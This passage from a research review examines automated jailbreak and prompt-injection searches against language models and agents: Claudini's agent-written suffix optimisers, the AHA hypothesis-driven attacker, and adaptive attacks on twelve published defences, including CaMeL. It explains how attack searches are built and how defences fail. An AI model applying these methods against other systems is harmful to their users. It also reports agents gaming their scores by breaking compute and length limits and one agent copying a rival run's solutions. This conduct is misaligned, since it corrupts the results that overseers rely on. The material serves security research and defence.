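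Hagendorff and colleagues also say that reasoning models make jailbreaking inexpensive for non-experts, but their own tests suggest that an expert must first write the attacker's instructions. The attackers did not seem able to succeed when they were only told briefly to jailbreak the target. They needed longer instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive pretesting and which suggested ways to persuade the target. The attackers mostly kept to these strategies and added little of their own. Because a non-expert could reuse the instructions, the researchers withheld them.

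Some attackers also stopped early. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted its success, cited safety concerns and withdrew. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and made no further requests. Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more detail, which helps explain why it had the highest average score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

A simple countermeasure worked well against DeepSeek-R1 in a small test. The researchers added a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harmful content. Across ten requests, only five of 900 replies then got the top score. The attacker had no chance to adapt to the instruction, and the researchers did not measure how much it would interfere with ordinary use.

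The paper describes a risk of "alignment regression", in which each generation of models becomes better at undermining the safety training of earlier ones. The jailbreak curve predicts the same for old targets. But this experiment tested four attackers at one point in time, so it can't show a trend across generations. It also doesn't show that the newest targets are becoming easier to break.

*AB jailbreaking* offers weak evidence that a stronger attacker model helps. It describes a program that combines rewriting by a language model with an optimised suffix, and tests it on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The attack succeeded on an average of 93% of requests across four sets, and on 99% in one of them. The program's developers attribute the 99% to using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, to write the variations for that set. But the requests in that set were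 also different, and with a rise from only 93% to 99%, it is hard to tell whether the model or the requests explain it.

### Who can use a strong attacker?

Developers have the easiest access to strong attackers because they can train their best model to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, without worrying about refusals. An outsider can rent a strong model, but it may refuse, sabotage its own attacks or stop halfway, and its provider may close the account. These obstacles vary in strength. Three of the four reasoning models attacked effectively with their safety training intact, and refusals in the injection tests fell by half after the researchers revised their program.

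The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. Some open-weight models are good attackers even without retraining. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on more requests than either of the closed models that Hagendorff and colleagues used as attackers.

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, and the jailbreak formula gives a rough idea of how much protection that lag provides. Suppose capability at the frontier rises by $r$ units of logit per year, and the best open model is $L$ years behind. If the target is the newest closed model, then

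$$\text{gap} = -rL, \qquad \text{logit}(\text{success}) = -0.79 - 1.73\,rL$$

At an assumed rate of one unit per year, an open attacker would succeed 7% of the time if it is a year behind, 16% if it is six months behind, and 23% if it is three months behind. General progress doesn't change these figures if both sides keep the same pace, but a shorter lag raises them. An outsider's chance of success against the newest model therefore depends on how quickly open models catch up.

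If a model stays in service unchanged, the lag only delays the problem. If an open attacker is a year behind when the target is released, the predicted success rate is 7% at first, 31% a year later and 72% after two years. These predictions are as uncertain as the curve they come from, which may not apply to injections at all.

Even if open models catch up with closed ones in general capability, attacks developed on an open model may still fail against a closed one, since GCG strings rarely transferred between models from different developers. Hofer and colleagues leave open whether this will change as open models approach the frontier. Attackers who can query the closed model directly avoid the problem, because they need the open model only to write the attacks and can get feedback from the real target.

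## Can AI agents run and improve the attack search themselves?

In the searches described so far, people wrote the program and models carried out steps within it. PAIR's attacker model writes the next lighthouse message, but it can't change how many conversations run in parallel or which candidates are kept. A coding agent could change all of this, because the search is a program. It could write a search algorithm, run it, look at the results and write a better one, as the people who developed GCG and TAP did. A better algorithm can be more useful than a better message, because anyone who has it can run it on new targets.

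### Breaking defences in 2025

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests part of this job on an older problem, adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers have published many defences against such images. The benchmark gives an agent the code of one defence and 1,000 images, and the agent must write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. The defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

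The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code, which is often untidy, and 24 that Google rewrote as teaching exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% or 17% of the defences in research code (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of the 51.

Most of the difficulty came before the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues had the agent get each defence running, make it differentiable so that gradients could pass through it, take a single gradient step, and then repeat such steps many times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable, took a useful gradient step on 13 and broke 11. General-purpose coding agents that weren't given these stages broke none. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because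 the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

Attempts cost from \$0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to \$3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Each research defence broken cost about \$3 to \$4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about \$64 with o1, which broke only three. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the success rates are out of date. The gap between tidy and untidy code still matters for newer results, because the experiments below gave their agents tidy code.

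### An agent in place of the researcher

In *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues asked an agent to improve the attack algorithms themselves. Panfilov also led the separate study of capability gaps. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus had the code and results of 33 published methods, most of them derived from or related to GCG, and a script for scoring new ones. The design follows autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly rewrites the training code of a small language model.

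In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It reads its log and the code and results of earlier methods.
2. It writes a new optimiser, which may be a variant of an old one.
3. It runs the optimiser on a fixed set of targets with a fixed amount of computation.
4. It inspects the resulting loss and notes what to try next.

The agent writes a search program rather than the attack text itself. Given a model and a target reply, the program searches for a suffix that makes the model produce that reply. Each attack has a fixed compute budget, so the agent can't improve its results simply by making the search longer. In the main experiments, the budget was $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per attack. For a model with 7 billion parameters and inputs this short, that is enough for roughly 300,000 evaluations, close to the 256,000 in a full run of the original GCG.

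In the practice task, the optimiser had to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model reply with ten specific random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so an optimiser should do well on them only if it searches well. The team moved the agent to another small open model whenever progress stalled, and used three in all.

For comparison, Optuna, a standard tuning program, adjusted the settings of the 25 best earlier methods, with 100 trials each. The agent's sixth method beat the best result from those 2,500 trials. After 100 experiments, the agent's lowest loss was 0.12, compared with 1.41 for the best tuned method. These losses appear to be averages per token. If so, a loss of 0.12 means the model produces all ten wanted tokens about 30% of the time, and a loss of 1.41 means it does so less than one time in a million.

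But the improvement was uneven. Averaged over five models on unseen targets, the agent's best method had a lower loss than the best tuned method (1.85 against 2.51). On Llama-2-7B, its loss was higher than plain GCG's (4.49 against 4.15), even though the agent had practised on that model.

### From random tokens to prompt injection

The team also applied the new algorithms to Meta-SecAlign-70B, the open model trained to resist prompt injection. Each of 50 tests put a harmless instruction in the trusted part of the input and an injection in the untrusted part, meant to make the model reply with one fixed word. The best methods written by Opus 4.6 and by Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the team also tried as the agent, succeeded in all 50 tests. The best of the tuned earlier methods succeeded in 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's method succeeded 92% of the time and Opus's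 84%.

The algorithms carried over well to Meta-SecAlign and prompt injection, a model and a task that neither agent had worked on. The program used Meta-SecAlign's gradients to search for a new suffix. This differs from transferring finished attack strings, which mostly failed when Hofer and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.

The task was also easier than attacking a working assistant, because printing one word requires no tool call. The researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter model in a compressed form. They also fed it the suffix as token numbers, whereas the sender of an email can send only text. When software converts that text back into tokens, it may produce a different sequence from the one the search optimised, and the team didn't require its suffixes to survive the conversion. The 100% result is good evidence that the new optimisers are better than the old ones, but it doesn't measure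 how often a planted email would work.

In a separate experiment, methods from the same loop also beat all the earlier ones at fooling an open safety classifier on requests the agent hadn't seen.

### The library, the model and the scaffold

An agent that starts with 33 working methods has a large advantage over one that starts with nothing. To measure this advantage, Claudini repeated the random-token experiment with only GCG in the library, although the agents could still use the internet. It also tested other agents with the full library. The table shows the lowest average loss on Qwen2.5-7B.

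| Agent and scaffold | GCG only | Full library | Full library, unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 2.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode | not tested | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.03 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | not tested | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best earlier method after tuning | | 1.41 | 2.24 |

GPT-5.5 with the library did better than Opus 4.6 without it, so in this experiment a good library helped more than a better agent. The library also shrank the gap between the two agents from 3.91 to 0.94. Even the 2.12 doesn't measure what Opus could do from scratch, because Opus went online, found a published way to speed up GCG, and downloaded the small extra model it needs. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

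In 2025, Carlini and colleagues gave the agent a research paper that already described how to break the defence, but its success rate hardly rose. Claudini's library contains measured results and working code that an agent can run and modify straight away. Claudini's agents were also about a year newer, so the two experiments can't show whether better material or better models made the difference.

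Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on unseen targets. The difference of 0.02 is tiny compared with the variation between targets. GPT-5.5 did far worse than either and only just beat the tuned methods, which may be partly because of its scaffold, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The gap between Kimi and GLM-5.1 is better evidence that the choice of model matters, because both ran in OpenCode. However, each result seems to come from a single run.

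Kimi's result is the most useful to an outside attacker, because Kimi is an open-weight model that an attacker could run without a provider watching. The attack search also looks like ordinary numerical optimisation, with random tokens as the goal, so a model may be less likely to refuse it than a request to write a malicious email.

### New combinations of old ideas

The agents made progress mainly by combining published methods and adjusting their settings. For random tokens, Opus and Kimi independently combined the same two techniques, with different values for three settings. One technique, ADC, lets each position in the suffix hold a weighted mixture of tokens. The program can adjust these mixtures smoothly by gradient before forcing each one towards a single token. The other technique, LSGM, rescales gradients inside the model so that some paths through its layers count for more. Researchers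 had used LSGM with GCG's token swaps, and the agents applied it to ADC's mixtures instead.

The combination is much better than its parts. On unseen targets for Qwen2.5-7B, ADC alone had a loss of 8.62, worse than GCG's 7.62, and tuning with Optuna reduced it only to 5.24. The best method Opus wrote, which adds LSGM to ADC and changes how ADC sums its losses, reached 0.27. It was one of 46 variants of a single design that differed only in their settings. These results suggest that the published attacks could be improved a good deal, and that an agent can find the improvements by trying many combinations.

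The agents' most original ideas were ways to escape dead ends, such as replacing random tokens after a long period without improvement. In the random-token run, methods with this feature never beat the best loss, but the best method for the safety classifier uses a similar idea.

The Claudini team found no fundamentally new algorithm and suspect their scaffold is one reason. The agent had to submit a complete attack run every time, whereas a human researcher would stop halfway, examine a failure and test a small idea. They therefore treat the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a more flexible scaffold would lead to new principles rather than just more combinations of existing methods.

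### Gaming the score

A low loss is useful only if it comes from a better search. In one of the classifier runs, Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements at about version 95 of 189 and began to game the score. It made the suffix longer than allowed, tried many random starting points, and got around the limit on computation by starting new runs from the best suffix of an earlier run. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but these tricks didn't help on unseen cases.

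GPT-5.5 found a simpler shortcut within eight attempts at the random-token task. Because the suffix was longer than the target reply, the program could start with a suffix that already contained the reply. This broke no rules and produced a loss of 0.09, but the method did worse on Meta-SecAlign-70B than the best tuned earlier method. The researchers told the agent not to use the trick and left that version out of the main comparison. No other agent found the shortcut, so GPT-5.5's weak results elsewhere don't look like a simple lack of ingenuity.

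In the run with only GCG in the library, the Codex agent noticed that a Claude Code run was competing for the same GPUs. It read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The team stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Testing on unseen targets can expose a method that works only on its training cases, but it wouldn't have revealed this copying, so someone still had to watch the agents.

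### Searching without the weights

All the methods from Claudini need the target's gradients, so an attacker can't run them on a closed model. The team sees little potential for serious misuse, both for this reason and because the attacks aren't dramatically stronger than earlier ones.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) adapted the autoresearch loop to targets whose weights the attacker can't see. The targets were Claude Code and Codex, two production agents that can edit files and run commands. In these tests they ran MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results don't show how Claude Code would do with a Claude model or Codex with a GPT model. Both agents also ran in isolated containers, without the usual requests for a user's approval.

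The attacker, called AHA, is also an agent. It used Claude Opus 4.8 when attacking Claude Code and GPT-5.5 when attacking Codex. AHA keeps explanations of why attacks worked, while most search programs keep the texts that worked. At the start of each round, one sub-agent writes a hypothesis and the evidence that would refute it. For the lighthouse message, the hypothesis might be that the email assistant copies any line that looks like part of a newsletter's layout. A summary that left out such a line would count against that hypothesis.

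Another sub-agent then writes an attack based on the hypothesis, and the program runs it on the target. Because the hypothesis comes first, AHA can't invent an explanation afterwards to fit a lucky success. A separate sub-agent reads the record of the target's actions and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or undecided.

AHA accepts an explanation only if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and enough confidence. With $C$ confirmations and $F$ refutations,

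$$\text{confidence} = \frac{C+1}{C+F+2} \geq 0.6$$

Three confirmations and one refutation give a passing score of 0.67, but a second refutation lowers it to 0.57, which fails. Every ten rounds, a critic reviews the collection for weak hypotheses, gaps and signs of gaming. A search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if a monitoring program stops it.

### One attempt on each new case

The searches produced 117 accepted explanations, and the largest group concerns agents that accept unproven claims of authority. Mao and colleagues then froze each collection and gave the attacker one attempt at each unseen case, without feedback. In AgentHazard, the user is the attacker and pursues a harmful goal over several messages. AgentDyn tests indirect prompt injection, and DTap includes both kinds of attack. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three models and both coding agents.

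| Benchmark | AHA | AutoRISE | Attacks published with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 76.1% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| DTap | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Average | 47.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |

AutoRISE, in which an agent keeps rewriting an attack program, had the highest average of the five rival searches. AHA beat it by 14 points, and a better model doesn't explain the gap because AutoRISE could use the same attacker models. However, the fixed attacks that came with the benchmarks did better on average than all five rivals. They trailed AHA by 10 points on average and did slightly better than it on DTap. On AgentDyn, the relevant benchmark for prompt injection alone, AHA nearly tripled the success rate of the published attacks but still failed more than three times out of four.

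The explanations were fairly useful on models other than the one AHA had studied. On AgentHazard in Claude Code, explanations found on one model were on average 88% as successful on a second model as explanations found on the second model itself. AHA writes a new attack for every case, so it can adapt the explanations, but explanations from DTap succeeded only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn.

### How much the loop contributes

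Mao and colleagues removed parts of AHA's loop while keeping the attacker model the same. Removing the check against refuting evidence lowered success on unseen cases by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Removing the critic lowered it by about 6 points, and accepting explanations after one success lowered it by about 4. In one setting, removing the critic barely changed success during the search, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on unseen cases by 17.8 points. Opus's gamed scores in Claudini also show that good results during a search may not carry over.

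The attacker model also mattered. In tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, the researchers replaced Opus 4.8 with Qwen-3.7-Max, the model that most of the rival searches used.

| Benchmark | AHA with Opus 4.8 | AHA with Qwen-3.7-Max | Best rival with Qwen-3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 85.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| AgentDyn | 37.5% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| DTap | 59.2% | 53.1% | 52.0% |

On AgentHazard, AHA lost its whole advantage over these rivals with the weaker model. On AgentDyn, switching to that model lowered AHA's score by only 3.6 points, and AHA still led by nearly 11. The loop may therefore help more with planted text than with direct requests, but AgentDyn had only 56 unseen cases, so that lead amounts to just six cases.

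The scaffold around the target can matter even more than the attacker's loop. When the researchers replayed DTap's published attacks on MiniMax-M2.7, 53.1% succeeded in Claude Code and 16.3% in Codex. On Kimi K2.6, 36.7% succeeded in Claude Code and 58.2% in Codex. Neither scaffold was safer for both models, so a success rate measured in one scaffold may be badly wrong for the same model in another.

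AHA's explanations can also guide repairs. Mao and colleagues wrote a fix for each group of explanations that occurred on AgentHazard, such as checking authorisation before a privileged action. Together the fixes lowered AHA's success there by 41 points. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because the researchers replayed existing attacks and didn't let AHA search again with the fixes in place.

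### People, money and disclosure

Both loops can run for hours without anyone writing an attack by hand, and AHA is designed to work overnight without asking for approval. People still prepare and supervise the runs. Mao and colleagues had to connect each benchmark to two different coding agents, define what the attacker could change and hide the unseen cases. The Claudini team collected and adapted 33 methods, chose when to switch models and stepped in when agents took shortcuts.

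The direct costs are modest. Claudini used subscriptions priced at \$200 for Claude Code, \$100 for Codex and \$20 for OpenCode, and gave each run five A100 GPUs. GPT-5.5's run with the full library used 260 million tokens and averaged about 19 minutes per experiment, or 32 hours for 100 experiments. At the \$3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the GPUs would cost at most about \$475. Without a subscription, the tokens would cost about \$1,300 at \$5 per million. Claudini published the resulting algorithms, so later users don't have to pay these costs again.

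AHA made 1,228 attempts on its targets over 18 searches, or about 68 per search, while AutoRISE made 1,743. Each attempt is a complete agent task, limited to 550,000 tokens and ten minutes. At \$5 per million tokens, an attempt would cost at most \$2.75 and an average AHA search under \$190, plus the cost of running the attacker's own models.

The Claudini team defend publishing their code by arguing that the weaknesses exist anyway and that secrecy would help only the attackers who find them. The ethics statement in *Agent Hacks Agents* acknowledges that its methods could expose reusable attack strategies and cites the use of sandboxes, but doesn't mention notifying the companies whose agents and models it tested. Panfilov, Romov and their colleagues want developers to run such searches before anyone else does, and argue that a defence that can't survive one can't credibly be called robust.

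## Do defences hold when the search adapts to them?

Developers often report that a new defence stops nearly every prompt injection, but until late 2025 most of them had tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues released a study, later published at USENIX Security 2026, that attacked twelve published defences with methods that could revise a text after every failure. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. The study left out a newer group of defences, which limit what a model can do if it is fooled. The evidence on those is more encouraging, but there is much less of it.

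### Why a fixed list overstates a defence

Let $s_D(x)$ be the probability that text $x$ achieves the attacker's goal despite defence $D$. Testing a fixed list $A$ gives an average, while an adaptive attacker looks for the best text in the much larger set $B$ that the search can reach:

$$\text{fixed-list rate} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} s_D(x), \qquad \text{adaptive rate} \approx \max_{x \in B} s_D(x)$$

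A developer can reduce the first number to zero without changing the second. If a filter blocks all 50 lighthouse messages in circulation, the success rate on that list is 0%, but the attacker needs only one new message that the filter misses. The problem is worse if the developer built the filter from the same 50 messages.

Sometimes testing with a fixed list of attacks shows no difference between a defended model and an undefended one. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but their search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

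*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The effect of adapting may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

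Knowledge of old attacks also becomes less useful over time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind search in which 16 agents share notes and scores while they look for an injection. The team ran the search against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 100 scenarios and varied what the agents knew about earlier attacks. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted 150 attempts.

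| Attacker model | No list of strategies | List from an older Gemini | List built up during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

The old list helped the weaker attacker but barely helped the stronger one. Strategies that had just worked on the current target helped both. The last column describes an attacker who can use what they learned in one scenario in the next, so it doesn't apply to someone with a single victim.

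### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences with gradient search, reinforcement learning, rewriting by a language model, and human attackers. They tested eight of the defences against both the rewriting search and human attackers on AgentDojo, and the other four against reinforcement learning, adding gradient search in one case.

In the rewriting search, Gemini 2.5 Pro revises samples from a pool of earlier attempts, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The program groups the pool by length and diversity so that one successful style doesn't fill the pool. Each search could send the target up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios.

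The table gives results from the October 2025 version of the paper. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates are shares of scenarios, and the median is taken over successful searches only.

| Defence | Users' tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
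| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The search had up to 800 tries, while the fixed attack had only one. However, half of the successful searches against undefended Gemini needed no more than 13 queries, so long searches can't explain most of the difference.

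### What each kind of defence assumes

Spotlighting is a prompting defence that marks or transforms the text a tool returns, so that the model can tell where it came from. Another prompting defence repeats the user's request after that text. Both rely on the model to stop obeying text that it can identify as untrusted, but the marks and reminders are only more input, and nothing forces the model to act on them.

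In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Spotlighting looked strongest on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist injections, where the fixed attack succeeded in 1% of scenarios. The search succeeded in 99%, as it did on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is true of those three models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The researchers believe a larger budget would close that gap, but they didn't test this.

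Training defences, such as Meta-SecAlign, fine-tune a model on examples of attacks and rely on it learning a general rule from them. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, and search raised that to 96%. Other attackers, including the small trained attacker of Yin and colleagues and the algorithms that agents wrote in Claudini, have since beaten versions of the same model. Circuit Breakers, a training defence against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases against attacks that used reinforcement learning.

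Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance also failed. Searching for new attacks throughout training worked, but it made the classifiers robust only to the kinds of attack included in the search.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Detectors rely on injections looking different from ordinary text. But ordinary email is full of requests, so a detector strict enough to catch a politely worded injection will also block genuine messages.

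PIGuard resisted the search best, but the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios on Gemini. With PIGuard in place, the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks, about half as many as without it. The search also received each detector's confidence score. An attacker could get that score by running a copy of a public detector, but might not get it from a closed service.

The last two defences rely on hidden checks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they probably came from planted text, so MELON flags them. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of attack. Each defence fails if an injection succeeds without triggering its check, and a search can find such injections. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search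 beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker model knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when it knew how MELON worked.

### People against one program

In the human competition, participants entered text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The search program's 69% and the participants' collective 100% come from the 29 scenarios that both attempted.

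The collective result depends heavily on how many people took part. If each of 300 participants had a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The program ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved its result considerably.

Individual results make a fairer comparison. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. So in 2025 automated search could already match a skilled individual on these tasks, but developers who relied on it alone would have missed weaknesses that a crowd could find.

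The balance seems to have shifted since then. Besides OpenAI's results with GPT-Red, Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people wrote for other models in the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition, now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own search still finds injections, even against the strongest Gemini model they tested. They interpret this as human red-teaming nearing saturation. But the human attacks were another fixed list, so their low success rate doesn't show what the same people would achieve if they could practise on the new models.

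The goals differ too. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a task about tutoring. They wanted to test whether a model follows planted instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model may more strongly resist a planted request to steal data.

### What the attacks cost

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who spend "considerable resources" on beating it. This is a sensible way to find out whether a defence can fail, but an attack success rate above 90% then shows only that a well-resourced attacker can get through, not how many resources the attack requires.

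Their query counts give part of the answer. With Spotlighting on Gemini, the median successful search needed 14 queries, one more than with no defence. With PIGuard it needed 46. PIGuard also made 29% of searches fail, and an attacker has to pay for those as well. If failed searches used all 800 queries and the median is typical of the successful ones, each success against PIGuard took about

$$46 + \frac{0.29}{0.71} \times 800 \approx 370 \text{ queries}$$

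Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker could reasonably have given up after 200. That attacker would have needed about 130 queries per success, assuming that giving up early lost few successes. On these rough figures, PIGuard multiplied the number of queries needed per success by 10 to 28, even though the search had broken it by the usual measure. That matters to an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries, but PIGuard also made the assistant fail at half of the tasks it used to manage, which few users would accept.

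Every candidate needed a query to the target, a call to Gemini 2.5 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting, and a call to the scoring model. The reinforcement learning attacks ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each case, and used a closed model that had no safety training and that an outsider probably couldn't obtain. Nasr and colleagues give no prices, so their results can't show whether breaking a defence was becoming cheaper.

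### Training on more varied attacks

By 2026, some developers were testing their own defences with adaptive attackers from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), for example, trains a separate attacker against each defended version of a model. He et al. went further and changed the attacks used in training, because attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat whatever worked first.

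They first showed that simply adding adaptive attacks to the training data can backfire. When they trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from RL-Hammer, the attacks fell almost entirely into two patterns. The model learned to resist those, but its failure rate on one family of unseen attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Their defence, RETA, has two stages:

1. An attacker model earns a reward for success and an extra reward for using a strategy that earlier attacks don't already explain. A language model summarises the strategy behind each text, so rewording an old attack earns little.
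2. The defended model trains on the collected attacks. Before each action, it must reason about whether its planned tool calls follow from the user's request. It earns rewards for ignoring the injection, for finishing the user's task and for doing this check.

The check is meant to work even when an attacker rewords the planted text, because the attacker can't change what the user asked for. In a preliminary test with simpler training, adding the reasoning lowered the success rate of an adaptive genetic search from 40% to 27.5%, compared with 57.5% with no defence.

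The full version of RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% on one small model and 3.75% on the other. These averages would match 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials if each attack ran on 40 cases, as in the preliminary tests. RETA did much better than older training defences did under adaptive attack, but it may have faced weaker attackers than those of Nasr and colleagues. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign and MELON succeeded at most 50% of the time in the tests by He and colleagues, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues beat both defences in more than 70% of scenarios on every model. The two studies used different models, so independent researchers would need to attack RETA with a stronger search to settle this.

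RETA's rule could also hinder legitimate work. It requires that the user's request alone justify every tool call. If a user asks the assistant to deal with whatever a colleague's email requests, the assistant has to take instructions from the email, and the rule gives little guidance on which ones to accept.

### Assuming that the model will be fooled

In December 2025 advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no amount of training or filtering will remove the risk of prompt attacks. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining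 risk may be a poor use for a language model.

His most important recommendation is to limit the system's actions with ordinary, deterministic code. One simple rule, from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so the email assistant shouldn't be able to send any while it reads a stranger's message. This would prevent an injection from making the assistant send a resignation letter, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering strangers automatically.

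David C accepts that marking untrusted text can make attacks harder. He is wary of blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. He is also wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine their texts and may reveal themselves in the process. Logging works less well against an attacker who has practised on a private copy of the system.

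CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies the same principle more precisely. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains the parts. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the ferry time in Tom's email and send it to Anna:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches Tom's email, extracts the time and sends it to Anna.
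2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the time. It can't send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels the time with its source and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

If Tom's email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards anything. But if the plan had to look up Anna's address in an email, an attacker could plant a different address, and the program would send the message there. A policy can use the labels to refuse to send private information to an address that came from an untrusted source. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that only allows or forbids email would let the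 message through.

The guarantee covers actions, and only within the limits of the policy. The quarantined model can still return a false ferry time or add a remark about lighthouses to a summary of today's messages.

### The price of restrictions and the remaining gaps

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, and developers have to rebuild their agent around its interpreter.

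The loss of seven percentage points depends on the mix of tasks. CaMeL suits tasks that the planning model can lay out before anyone reads the data, but it is much less suited to open-ended work, such as fixing whatever problem appears in a log file. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their search experiments because the systems' design would have made attacks fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the right actions depend partly on untrusted data.

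Several gaps remain even if the interpreter works perfectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels, in which an action reveals private information without sending it directly. For example, if a program fetches a public web page once for every unread message, the page's owner can count the messages. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, that text is labelled as trusted too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for plans, because it makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

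### Testing restrictions with adaptive attacks

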